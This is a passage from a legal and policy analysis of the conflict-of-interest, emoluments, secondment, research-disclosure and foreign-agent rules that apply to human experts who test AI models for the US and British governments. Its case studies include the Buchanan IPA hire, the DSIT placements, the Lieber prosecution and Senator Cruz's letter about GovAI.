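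The problem is worse in AI testing than in most fields because so few people do the work. Even when a government has no particular evaluator in mind, each qualified firm may have only one or two plausible candidates. If OLC treated every predictable choice as the government's own, many evaluators could do almost no outside work for foreign public bodies. That rule would go well beyond what OLC decided in 1982, though someone who takes the Clause's purpose seriously might accept it because Congress can always consent.

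It is also a weakness that OLC got facts from people who worked for the winner's employer or for the body that awarded the prize. In the Göteborg case, it relied mainly on the Commerce Department, which employed the scientist. The evidence that the jury had complete control came from the secretary of the award's own board, in a statement that a Commerce Department lawyer passed on by email. For the Nobel Peace Prize, OLC relied partly on a White House lawyer's summary of a phone call with the Nobel committee's secretary. Nothing suggests that any of these people misled OLC, and some of what they said was easy to check.

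A consulting contract gives people more reason to distort the facts. The evaluator wants the fee, the firm wants the contract, and her agency may fear that she will resign if it refuses permission. The foreign ministry knows best why it hired the firm, but no US official can compel it to answer. To apply the test properly, an agency should ask for the contract, any earlier drafts and the messages that first mentioned her. A letter from the firm saying that it chose her is much weaker evidence.

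No court appears to have ruled on the selection test. In November 2016, Clark searched a legal database for court decisions that interpreted the Clause and found only two. One rejected the claim of a soldier who objected to serving in a United Nations peacekeeping force. The other concerned the retirement pay of a former Coast Guard member who had worked for the government of Tasmania. Neither helps decide when a firm's choice of expert makes the money the firm's own.

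A judge might therefore be stricter than OLC and forbid any pay traceable to a foreign government, or be more lenient and forbid only pay that comes directly from one. Until a judge rules, agencies will follow OLC, and an evaluator's best protection is a written OLC opinion based on complete and accurate facts.

### The dispute over President Trump's businesses

Clark, a law professor at Washington University, argues that the Justice Department read the Clause broadly for a century and a half and prevented officials from taking foreign money even in small amounts or through an intermediary. In her account, the department abandoned that tradition on June 9, 2017, when it answered a lawsuit against President Trump by adopting his private lawyers' much narrower reading.

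The lawsuit was the first of three. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, an anti-corruption group, filed it three days after Trump's inauguration. The District of Columbia and Maryland sued next, followed by Senator Richard Blumenthal and 195 other members of Congress. All the plaintiffs said Trump was violating the Clause by taking foreign governments' money through his businesses. One allegation was that Kuwait's embassy had moved its National Day party to his Washington hotel from the Four Seasons, where it had reserved a date before the election.

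The Department replied that an emolument is a "profit arising from an office or employ". Under this definition, the Clause covers payments for official acts or for working as a foreign government's consultant, but not the profits of a private business unrelated to the official's position. The Department pointed out that George Washington exported flour and cornmeal to England and Portugal while he was president. It warned that under a broader definition, an official could break the law by owning shares in a company that sold something to a foreign government, or by earning royalties when a foreign public university bought his book.

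The Department also said its reading was consistent with OLC's record, because every published opinion forbidding a payment involved employment or something similar. Clark replies that the 1993 opinion on law partners does not fit this description. The Department mentioned that opinion only in footnotes, and in the second and third lawsuits it added that law partnerships were different from other businesses. Clark notes that the Department quoted nothing from the opinion to support this.

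She answers the example about royalties with an argument much like the selection test. If a foreign university buys a president's book because its librarians want it, the university is acting independently and the money is not the state's. If a government orders its universities to buy the book in order to enrich him, he can't keep the royalties. This is a good answer for books but less convincing for shares. When a foreign ministry buys software from a company, the state has made the choice, but it may not know who the shareholders are.

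Take Care (2017), a legal blog, also acknowledged that the Department's examples had some force. It suggested that OLC's older approach could deal with them by asking whether a payment had any potential to influence the officer. It added that the Department's own definition seemed to cover some of the payments in the lawsuit, since if diplomats booked rooms at the hotel because its owner was the president, his profit arose from his office.

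An appeals court overturned one of the two district court rulings against the Department, ruling that the plaintiffs had no right to sue. The litigation, which ended in 2021, was mainly about the meaning of "emolument", so it did not change the selection test.

The answers to the four offers above also stay the same, because all four involve a consultant's fee. The dispute could matter to an evaluator who owns a business. Suppose she holds a full-time government post and owns a third of a company that sells testing software to a foreign ministry. She probably can't accept her share of the profit from those sales under the 1993 opinion, but she might be able to under the Department's 2017 definition.

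Clark warns that the narrow definition would let any official take unlimited foreign money through his own business. She concedes that the ordinary conflict-of-interest laws, which do not bind the president, would limit what most other officials could do for a government that was paying them. The evaluator would do better not to rely on the 2017 definition, because the Department proposed it while defending Trump in court. Its lawyers were trying to explain why the 1993 opinion did not apply to him without calling that opinion wrong.

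## Secondees whose home employer keeps paying them

A university or think tank lends a secondee to a government agency, often keeps paying her, and takes her back afterwards. Her outside salary can therefore pay for her government work, whereas a consultant's outside fee pays for outside work. American law normally makes it a crime for anyone but the government to pay a federal employee for her federal job, but the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets secondees' home employers do so.

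When a secondee's home employer keeps paying them, the conflict-of-interest laws treat the employer's financial interests as the secondee's own. They don't do the same for the interests of the employer's donors, though two recent disputes, one about the White House and one about Britain's technology department, were largely about donors.

### From proposal to return

A secondment may begin when an agency advertises, an official asks for someone he knows, or an employer offers one of its staff. The agency, the employer and the secondee then agree on the work, the length of the posting and who pays. An agency official directs her work during the posting, and she normally returns to her old job afterwards. In Britain, postings into government typically last from three months to two years, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

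The IPA sets the terms for most American secondments from universities and non-profits. Congress passed it to strengthen state and local governments, partly by lending them federal staff, but within a decade agencies were using it to bring in outsiders, according to *Governing by Assignment*, a Stanford Law School study by Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024). Eligible employers are state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres, and non-profits whose work concerns public management.

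An AI company therefore can't lend an engineer under the IPA. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021), the Defense Department has a separate exchange with private firms, but staff on loan from those firms may not work on purchasing or any other matter that would benefit their employer.

An IPA assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. All three parties have to approve a written agreement. The assignment takes one of two forms:

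| | Detail | Appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The secondee stays on her home employer's staff | She takes a regular federal post |
| Pay | The home employer pays, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of it | The agency pays on the federal scale |
| Legal status | A federal employee mainly for the purposes of ethics law | A federal employee for almost all purposes except retirement benefits |

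Nearly all secondees into federal agencies are on details. Either the agency or the home employer can end a detail at any time, and it ends automatically if the secondee loses their home job. The regulations call for 30 days' notice and a reason, but only "where possible". A university could therefore recall an evaluator halfway through a test that was going badly for one of its donors.

### The ban on outside salaries

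A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, generally forbids federal employees to accept a salary for their government work from anyone except the US government. It exempts special government employees, so a professor who tests models for 60 days a year in that capacity can keep her university salary.

Suppose a university pays a computer scientist $240,000 a year and lends her full-time to the American testing centre. The centre may reimburse the university for all, half or none of her salary. If it reimburses none, she works as a government evaluator while her entire salary comes from outside the government.

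Section 209 applies to her. But the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, has concluded that sharing the cost does not violate it, because Congress provided for such arrangements in the IPA. That reasoning depends on the agreement between the agency and the employer, so the scientist probably could not rely on it if a donor privately promised her another $50,000 for taking the post.

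A lower court had struck down a federal consumer agency's funding because it did not come through Congress's usual spending process, and Cui and colleagues thought the same constitutional reasoning might threaten secondments that outsiders pay for. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in May 2024.

### When the employer's interests count

Section 208 of the same code bars a federal employee from working "personally and substantially" on a particular matter in which she, or an organisation that employs her, has a financial interest. A secondee still works for her home employer, so if her university owns a large stake in a developer, she may have to leave the test of that developer's model to a colleague or obtain a waiver.

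A "particular matter" focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable group of them. Broad policy does not count, and Cui and colleagues conclude that much basic research doesn't either. A test of one company's model qualifies because it focuses on that company. Section 208 is therefore more likely to restrict a tester than an adviser who helps write a national AI strategy, though the adviser may have far more influence.

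A financial interest means a potential for gain or loss, so a university's general wish to stay on good terms with a developer would not be enough. But section 208 applies even when the financial interest doesn't conflict with the government's. In 1993 OLC considered a federal employee who had licensed foreign patent rights in her invention to a company. The government had its own agreement with the company to develop the invention and could have benefited from her help, but OLC still concluded that she could not work on it. An evaluator likewise can't avoid section 208 by arguing that her university and the government both want an accurate test.

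An exemption allows a professor on leave who works full-time for an agency to help write general rules that affect her university, such as rules on research grants. A part-time secondee can't use this exemption because she is not on leave. The exemption also doesn't cover tests of a single company's model.

Agencies have sometimes applied these rules late or badly. In the 1990s, a manager on loan from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to a Defense Department office directed $40.8 million in purchases to particular contractors. About $11 million of that went to Livermore, which had by then taken over paying the manager's salary. The office asked for a waiver only after the manager had started work.

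From 2011 to 2014, another secondee ran the policy division of the federal public housing office while she was deputy director of a non-profit that represented organisations the division regulated. The housing department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest".

A check before the posting starts, like the one the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires, could have caught both problems. Under HHS's *Details and Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Assignments* (2024), staff must have a signed agreement in place before a secondee begins, and an ethics official must certify that the proposed duties create no conflict.

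Such a check may still miss the interests of donors. If a foundation gives a university $50 million and also owns shares in a developer, the university may neither gain nor lose from a test of that developer's model. Section 208 would not attribute the foundation's shares to the secondee, even if the foundation funds her laboratory.

### Georgetown's researcher in the White House

Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and then held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to hire Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner published records of the hire in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's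 salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

Critics objected to who was funding CSET. Almost all of its money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021.

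Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the limits. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that AI fellows working under the IPA might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders", and named Moskovitz.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule while in government and that his only bosses were the President and senior White House aides. He said President Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked the RAND Corporation, which Matheny now runs, for his comment but reported no answer.

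The evidence that donors influenced Buchanan's work is weak. The government reimbursed Georgetown, so taxpayers paid for his work in the White House. Anthropic's letter came after the export limits were in place, so it doesn't show that the company or its investor had any part in them. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. But Buchanan kept a post at an institute that depended on one foundation, and someone in that position has a reason not to upset the foundation.

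In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits from them personally, but the charity now has a financial interest in Anthropic. Section 208 would attribute that interest to an employee the charity lent to a testing body, but generally not to an employee lent by a university that the charity had given money to.

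Cui and colleagues also describe a case in which donors had a more direct role. In March 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was funding staff in the White House science office. His philanthropic organisation replied that the office was "chronically underfunded" and that several non-profits had pooled their money to support fellowships. That December Politico reported that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration through the IPA, and Senator Chuck Grassley began a review the next month. Because outside money paid for government work in this case, donors could affect which government jobs existed as well as what the people in them wanted.

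### Three placements in the British technology department

DSIT, the parent department of Britain's AI Security Institute, took staff from three organisations with an interest in AI policy. In *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, an investigation for the news site openDemocracy, Shone (2026) reported that they came from the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty.

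The official in the headline was Laura Gilbert, who led data science and AI teams at the centre of government until January 2025. According to Shone, the Tony Blair Institute hired her and sent her straight back to her old job, an arrangement that might have got around rules limiting lobbying by former civil servants.

Gilbert gave openDemocracy (2026) a different account. She said that the Ellison Institute had seconded her for a short handover while her team moved into DSIT. OpenUK's biography, *Dr Laura Gilbert*, also describes her as an Ellison Institute employee, with one day a week on secondment to the Tony Blair Institute and another at DSIT.

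The Tony Blair Institute said she had "agreed to help oversee the transfer of her team", and the Ellison Institute did not respond. After four months she left DSIT and became head of AI at the Tony Blair Institute. Which institute employed her matters less than it might, because Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, founded the Ellison Institute and is a major funder of the Tony Blair Institute.

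In the second, clearer case, the Tony Blair Institute paid for Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser, to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. Shone reported that Westgarth claimed a key role in drafting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. But openDemocracy quoted his LinkedIn page only on "delivering" the plan, which may mean only that he helped carry it out. The institute replied that the secondment was public knowledge and that Westgarth had announced it at the time.

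Faculty sent a mid-level employee to DSIT for four months from October 2024. Before Peter Kyle became technology secretary, Faculty had also lent him someone for one day a week over two months. Labour valued that help at £36,000, which openDemocracy calculated was about £600 an hour. That rate looks more like a consultancy's fee than a salary. Since Labour took office, Faculty has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from the education and housing departments. In its report, openDemocracy identified no link between the contracts and the secondee. The government would not describe the secondee's work, and Faculty did not respond.

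Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, saw the placements as a sign that large technology companies were gaining control of British policy. A spokesperson replied that the government made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise, and that the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees.

### Who pays the Tony Blair Institute

Ellison's foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to the Tony Blair Institute since 2021, according to the New Statesman. Lighthouse Reports (2025), which worked from the institute's accounts and American non-profit filings, reported that his company, Oracle, had earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022. Ellison therefore has a commercial interest in British technology policy.

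The institute also works for foreign governments. Advisory contracts with governments are one of its main sources of income, and its revenue was $161.3 million in 2024, according to InfluenceWatch's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*. The Guardian reported that the institute had signed a multimillion-pound deal to advise the Saudi government and had advised Azerbaijan. The institute says that Ellison is one of many major funders, that donations are ring-fenced and that there is no conflict of interest.

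Ring-fencing only partly addresses the concern, because when a donor pays for one programme, the institute can spend the money it saves on another. But none of these reports traces Westgarth's salary to Ellison or to a foreign government.

His salary would probably count as the institute's own money under OLC's approach to intermediaries, as long as no foreign government had picked him. OLC's stricter rule applies to partners who share in a firm's profits, and he was an employee. A British ethics adviser would have to judge the risk without such a test.

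Britain's Office for National Statistics provides a more direct example of a link to a foreign state. Its *FOI reference*, a reply to an information request, lists three secondees since July 2024, from England's health service, the Ellison Institute and New Zealand's government statistics agency. Only one was on the office's payroll, and the office did not say which. At least one of the Ellison Institute and the New Zealand agency was therefore apparently paying someone to work inside the British office.

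An American evaluator who held a covered office would need the consent of Congress to accept pay from New Zealand's agency, even though an exchange between statisticians from friendly countries may be harmless.

Outsiders can't easily find out how common such arrangements are. In a March 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a DSIT minister said that individual units within the department arranged secondments and kept the data. The US government has a similar gap. Its personnel office required a copy of every IPA agreement until 1996.

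### Who asked for whom

When a foreign government pays an expert through a firm, OLC asks who chose the expert. The same question is useful for secondments, although section 209 doesn't require anyone to ask it. An employer that offers an agency one named person free of charge has largely chosen a government official. If the agency advertises a post and picks from 50 applicants, the employer has much less control over who gets it.

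| Secondee | Who paid | Who proposed the secondee |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown, with monthly reimbursement from the US government | Matheny hired him from inside the White House |
| Laura Gilbert | Not reported | Unclear, though the word "agreed" suggests that somebody asked her |
| Tom Westgarth | The Tony Blair Institute | Not reported |
| Faculty's employee | Not reported | Not reported |

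Buchanan's case shows how the selection test could miss an agency that recruits mostly from its leaders' former workplaces, even without outside pressure. His hiring appears to pass the test, because a government official chose him and there is no evidence that Georgetown or its donors did. But that official had founded the institute where Buchanan worked.

Open competition would reduce this risk. DSIT advertised 12-month, part-time secondments starting in autumn 2026 for people with links to partner organisations such as the Royal Society and the trade association techUK. Competition works less well if only a few people in the country can do the job, which may be true of some AI testing.

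Buchanan and Westgarth worked on policy rather than model testing. A policy adviser could favour a whole industry without treating any company unfairly. A seconded tester makes narrower judgements, but she also learns how unreleased models behave and which of their safeguards fail, and takes that knowledge back to her employer.

These cases are relevant to AI testers mainly because secondees expect to return to their home employer. A tester who expects to return to a laboratory that depends on one donor has the same reason to please that donor as a policy adviser in the same position. If the donor has a stake in the developer, the agency should assign the test to someone else, whether or not section 208 requires it.

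### The case for borrowing experts

American science agencies rely heavily on secondees. Cui and colleagues found that the National Science Foundation had 58 people on IPA assignments in 1989. By 2022, people on these assignments made up 12.3% of its staff. About half the staff of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency were on IPA assignments. The White House science office approved 32 assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, many of them for people from non-profits and federally funded research centres.

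Agencies use secondment because ordinary federal hiring is slow and federal pay often can't match outside salaries. A professor who wouldn't give up a permanent post for a government job may agree to two years' leave on her existing pay. Secondees can also start work before Congress has funded a new office, as they did in the Obama administration's behavioural science team.

Britain has similar difficulties. Computing's *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent* reported Gilbert's 2025 warning that a lack of technical talent was putting the government's plans at risk. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026) found that the government had not always managed to use academic expertise in its decisions. Cui and colleagues argue that for some technical work, "governing by assignment" is the only way to govern at all.

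They also point out that a tenured professor depends less on her home employer than other secondees do, because her job there is secure. This is a good reason to worry less about her than about a contractor who needs the next sale, but it applies much less to a junior researcher whose contract ends when a donor's grant does.

The shortage of experts is a strong argument for borrowing them, but a weaker one for letting anyone other than the government pay them. The White House reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan. The British government pays the full cost of its fellowships for AI engineers at 10 Downing Street, according to Imperial College London's *Secondment Opportunities in No10 Downing Street for Research Staff*. Reimbursement stops donors from deciding which government jobs to pay for, but it doesn't remove a secondee's wish to please the employer she will return to.

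Reimbursing home employers would be expensive for the American testing centre, whose annual budget is between $10 million and $15 million. Ten secondees at $300,000 each would cost $3 million, or 20% to 30% of that budget. If the centre can afford to reimburse only some employers, it should start with those that depend on a single donor.

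## Disclosure rules for researchers with foreign posts and funders

The Foreign Emoluments Clause probably doesn't cover most of the guest researchers, professors on government grants and contractors' engineers who help the US government test AI models. For these people, the government relies mainly on research-security rules, which require them to disclose foreign posts and funding and forbid some foreign arrangements. Laws on foreign agents may also apply to someone who takes instructions as well as money from abroad.

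### What researchers have to disclose

Most of the disclosure rules go back to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021. He ordered the agencies that fund research to collect disclosures from people who lead federally funded projects, people who help decide who gets the money, and researchers in federal laboratories "whether or not Federally employed". The American testing centre is part of NIST, which runs federal laboratories, so the rule probably applies to guest researchers who test models there.

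She would have to report her employers, her other posts (including unpaid and honorary ones), any part in a foreign government's talent programme, and all "other support" for her research. This includes non-monetary support and support from American sources. For example, she would have to report laboratory space lent by a foreign university and free computing time from an AI developer. She would also have to update her disclosure at least once a year.

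Peer reviewers and panel members who help allocate research money don't have to report other support. The memorandum may not apply at all to an adviser who only helps the centre choose its tests.

NSPM-33 also covers a "conflict of commitment", which arises when someone owes incompatible duties to two organisations, such as a duty to share information improperly with one of them. This definition suits foreign-funded evaluators better than a purely financial one, because they are more likely to leak a test than to distort its score.

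The memorandum directs agencies, so a researcher's duties depend on her agency's policies and forms. It is less clear which rules apply to a contractor who tests models on his own premises. A related statute covers research contracts as well as grants, but only from agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on outside research, according to FindLaw's *Disclosure of funding sources in applications for Federal research and development awards*. The statute excludes purchases for an agency's administrative needs. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is unlikely to count as an administrative need, but an agency could make sure by writing the disclosure duty into the contract.

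An agency can punish a false or missing disclosure by ending the person's contract or grant, or by barring them from federal funding. Lying in a disclosure can also be a crime.

### The ban on foreign talent programmes

Many governments run talent programmes to recruit scientists from abroad, who sometimes keep their American jobs. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 restricts these programmes in two ways.

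The stricter rule applies to people who work for a federal research agency. The U.S. Code required the White House science office to write guidelines forbidding them to join any foreign talent programme, even a friendly country's. The rule explicitly covers contractors, people on IPA assignments and special government employees, but exempts peer reviewers. It therefore applies to many evaluators whom the Emoluments Clause does not cover. Guest researchers are not on its list of personnel, but the list is not exhaustive.

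The science office then defined a talent programme very broadly in February 2024. The definition, quoted in the University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, covers any "program, position, or activity" that comes with foreign compensation, which can be a free trip or an honorific title. Read literally, the definition might include an ordinary summer teaching post, so an evaluator should ask her agency how it interprets the definition before she accepts one.

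The second rule bars researchers on federal grants and similar awards from taking part in a "malign" programme. They must certify, when they apply and every year afterwards, that they are not in one. The definition in the U.S. Code has two parts, and a programme must meet both to count as malign.

First, the programme must offer compensation in exchange for at least one of nine things. The most relevant to AI testing are:

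- passing on non-public information without permission
- hiding the arrangement from an employer or funding agency
- accepting a contract that is almost impossible to leave
- taking on a conflict of interest that breaks the terms of the grant

Second, the sponsor must be a country of concern or an organisation based in one, or the programme or university must appear on certain lists made under a 2019 defence law. The countries of concern are China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, and the Secretary of State can add others.

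This test differs from the one OLC applies to foreign payments. A private company in Shanghai can run a malign programme even if the Chinese state neither owns the company nor chose the researcher. If a Gulf university paid a grant-funded evaluator to keep her post there secret, she would break the disclosure rules by doing so, but the university's programme would be malign only if it or the university was on one of the lists.

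Agencies may not use the ban on malign programmes to stop ordinary scientific contact, such as publishing, attending conferences or advising foreign students, unless a listed university or programme funds or organises it.

### Universities' reports of foreign money

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act applies to universities rather than individuals. In 2025, it required a university to report gifts from and contracts with a foreign source if they totaled $250,000 or more in a calendar year. NSPM-33 ordered the Education Department to enforce this requirement and publish the reports in a usable form.

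A testing body could use the reports to check what an outside expert tells it. If a professor says that her laboratory has no foreign funding, but her university has reported a $2 million contract between that laboratory and a foreign ministry, the testing body would know to ask her about the contract. The reports cover the university's income but not the private income of its staff, so they would not show a consulting fee of any size that a ministry paid to the professor herself.

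### The Lieber case

Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, is the best-known scientist to have hidden payments of this kind. His research group received more than $15 million in federal grants between 2008 and 2019. In 2012 he signed a three-year contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state programme, without telling Harvard.

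The contract was worth up to $50,000 a month in salary, up to $150,000 in living expenses and about $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan, according to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023). He may have received much less than the maximum. He said his Chinese bank account held about $200,000 in 2014 and 2015, though the university paid only part of his salary into it.

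In April 2018 Lieber told Defense Department investigators that nobody had ever asked him to join the Thousand Talents Plan. In January 2019 he caused Harvard to tell the National Institutes of Health that he had never taken part. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of two counts of making false statements, two of filing false tax returns and two of failing to report a foreign bank account (Justice Department, *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*).

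Prosecutors asked the judge to sentence Lieber, who denied wrongdoing, to 90 days in prison and a $150,000 fine. In April 2023 the judge instead sentenced him to the two days he had already served, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution to the tax authorities.

The Lieber case shows how easily a disclosure system can fail. Harvard gave the government false information because it depended on Lieber to tell the truth. Section 117 would not have helped, since the Chinese salary went to him and not to Harvard. None of the six counts was for spying, stealing research or taking the salary, and the case doesn't show that the money changed his results or that he passed American secrets to Wuhan. It also doesn't bear on the Emoluments Clause, because he was a university grantee and the charges did not depend on his holding a federal office.

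The conviction also did not end the relationship that worried the government. Reuters (2026) reported that Lieber arrived in Shenzhen in April 2025, about two years after his sentencing, and now runs a state-funded institute that works on connecting electronics to the brain. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Reuters that Lieber was "Exhibit A" for the weakness of American legal tools. But disclosure rules were never meant to stop scientists from moving abroad. An AI evaluator who has reported every foreign payment can also leave for a foreign laboratory, where only her confidentiality duties would limit what she could share.

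### Innocent scientists and the China Initiative

The Lieber case was part of the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to combat Chinese economic espionage. Reuters describes his conviction as one of the programme's few wins. Critics said prosecutors treated mistakes on forms as evidence of disloyalty and singled out scientists of Chinese descent.

Two cases became central to that criticism, each of which kept a researcher under suspicion for more than a year. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, but a judge acquitted him in September 2021. They accused Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of concealing Chinese ties from the Energy Department, then dropped the charges in January 2022 after the department supplied information that undermined the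 case.

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the programme in February 2022. He said he had seen no sign that prejudice had influenced any decision, but accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias. He also said the threat from the Chinese government was real and the department would continue to pursue it.

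Olsen's reply deals with the prosecutors' motives, but an unbiased prosecutor can still ruin an innocent scientist's career if nobody is sure what the form required. NSPM-33 addresses that problem better by calling for standard forms and a reasonable chance to correct mistakes. Congress also ordered agencies to carry out the CHIPS Act's rules without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin.

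### NIST's foreign guest researchers

In early 2026, researchers at NIST heard that the agency would limit foreign guests to three years, counting time already spent there. NIST did not publish the policy, but a laboratory director confirmed it at a staff meeting on February 4, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Reviews would start in March with people from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and finish by the end of the year with people from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. NIST scientists understood that the limit would apply even to permanent US residents.

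Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) cites an anonymous official's estimate that NIST had about 500 international guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or recent graduates. A doctorate often takes five years or more, so the three-year cap would have forced many students to leave before finishing. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) demanded that NIST stop and explain itself to Congress.

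NIST then appeared to retreat. On March 6 its acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told staff by email that there was no explicit ban on guests from any country and no "mandated time limit or cap". Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that NIST had stopped shortening guests' agreements but had not restored the ones already shortened, and that some researchers were leaving anyway. Burkhardt wrote that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, and the agency doesn't appear to have announced a new guest policy since.

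The American centre also recruits guest researchers, but it isn't clear whether any of the affected guests worked on AI testing. Arvind Raman, who now leads both NIST and the centre, told senators in March that he wanted access to the best talent, with "appropriate safeguards". He said he knew of the reported limits only from the press.

A limit based on nationality is a poor safeguard against foreign pay. It would have removed a Canadian student with no foreign income but kept an American with a salary from Wuhan. Citizenship may matter for other reasons, such as a government's power to threaten relatives at home, but an agency worried about foreign pay should ask researchers about their foreign income.

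The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, has chosen a rule closer to that aim. Its letter of July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced that leading researchers on NSF projects would have to give up any posts at organisations on US restricted-party lists and any research support from them. NSF planned to apply the ban in the fiscal year that began in October. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that by December NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals for grants, but research organisations still feared that its restrictions would discourage useful collaborations.

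### Being funded and being directed

Disclosure rules are mostly about researchers who take foreign money, even if they never receive instructions, whereas foreign-agent laws are mostly about people who work for a foreign government, including those who do so unpaid, out of conviction.

| Law | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) | Political or certain other work in the United States at the order or request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign principal | The agent must register with the Justice Department and disclose the work and the money |
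| 18 U.S.C. 219 | A US public official acts as an agent who has to register under FARA | Makes this a crime, with up to two years in prison |
| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, political tier | A foreign power directs someone to try to influence British politics or government decisions | The arrangement must go on a register |
| The same scheme, enhanced tier | A listed foreign power directs someone to do almost anything in Britain | The arrangement must go on a register, even if the work isn't political |

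Under FARA, a "foreign principal" can be a foreign government or a company, charity or person abroad. FARA can cover work done at a foreign principal's "request". That word could include almost any favour, so in 1982 a federal appeals court placed its meaning somewhere between a command and a plea. FARA exempts purely academic or scientific work.

An evaluator who only runs tests is unlikely to need to register. But if a foreign ministry funds her research, then asks her to persuade American officials to adopt its testing standard, she may become its agent by agreeing. The grant makes it harder for her to argue that the request was only a suggestion.

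If she also tests models for the US government, section 219 could make her lobbying a crime. Its definition of a public official includes people who act for an agency in an official function, so it may cover some contractors whom the Emoluments Clause does not. But an agency head can exempt a special government employee from section 219, though not from the Emoluments Clause, by certifying that the national interest requires her employment.

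Britain's scheme opened in July 2025, initially with Russia and Iran in the enhanced tier. Under its guidance, funding alone doesn't count as direction, so a British evaluator wouldn't have to register just for holding a Saudi research grant. She would have to if the Saudi government told her to lobby ministers for looser rules on AI. The enhanced tier also covers non-political work, so a British evaluator whom Iran directed to run a software test in London would have to register.

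### Senator Cruz's letter about GovAI

In a November 2024 letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, Senator Ted Cruz accused the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, of breaking FARA by trying to shape American AI policy without registering as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the letter.

Cruz pointed out that GovAI was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, and collaborating with it on research. GovAI had also commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum and sent staff to lobby in Washington. It belonged to the American testing centre's consortium, and a NIST draft on the misuse of AI models cited its work several times. Its leaders lived in Britain, and Cruz called its American branch a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office.

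These facts are good evidence that GovAI tried to influence US policy. They are much weaker evidence that the British government was behind it, because Cruz identified no payment or instruction from that government, and two organisations can hold a conference together without either controlling the other.

Cruz's letter also implied that foreign money alone is enough to make an organisation a foreign agent under FARA. It quotes the statute as covering organisations whose activities a foreign principal has "financed, or subsidized", but in the full definition those words describe the body that gives the orders. Someone who takes orders from an American institute can therefore be a foreign agent if a foreign government pays for most of the institute's work, but taking foreign money does not make a researcher an agent if they take no orders.

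Cruz could have made a better argument that didn't involve the British government. FARA treats an organisation based abroad as a foreign principal, so GovAI itself could be the principal, and its American branch or the staff it sent to Washington could be its agents. Cruz came close to this argument when he stressed where GovAI was based, but he didn't separate it from his complaint about European governments. He did note that the academic exemption protects only people who do nothing but academic work, so it would not cover staff who lobby.

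The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) presented Cruz's letter as a call for a Justice Department investigation. But Cruz ends the letter by requesting only documents for his own inquiry, including any record of GovAI's registration, by December 12. GovAI said it was aware of the request.

The Justice Department doesn't appear to have taken any public action against GovAI. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. That made a prosecution over conferences and policy comments very unlikely. The department could still have asked GovAI to register, but the lack of public action doesn't establish that GovAI had no duty to do so.

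## Declarations, recusal, sale of assets, waivers and consent

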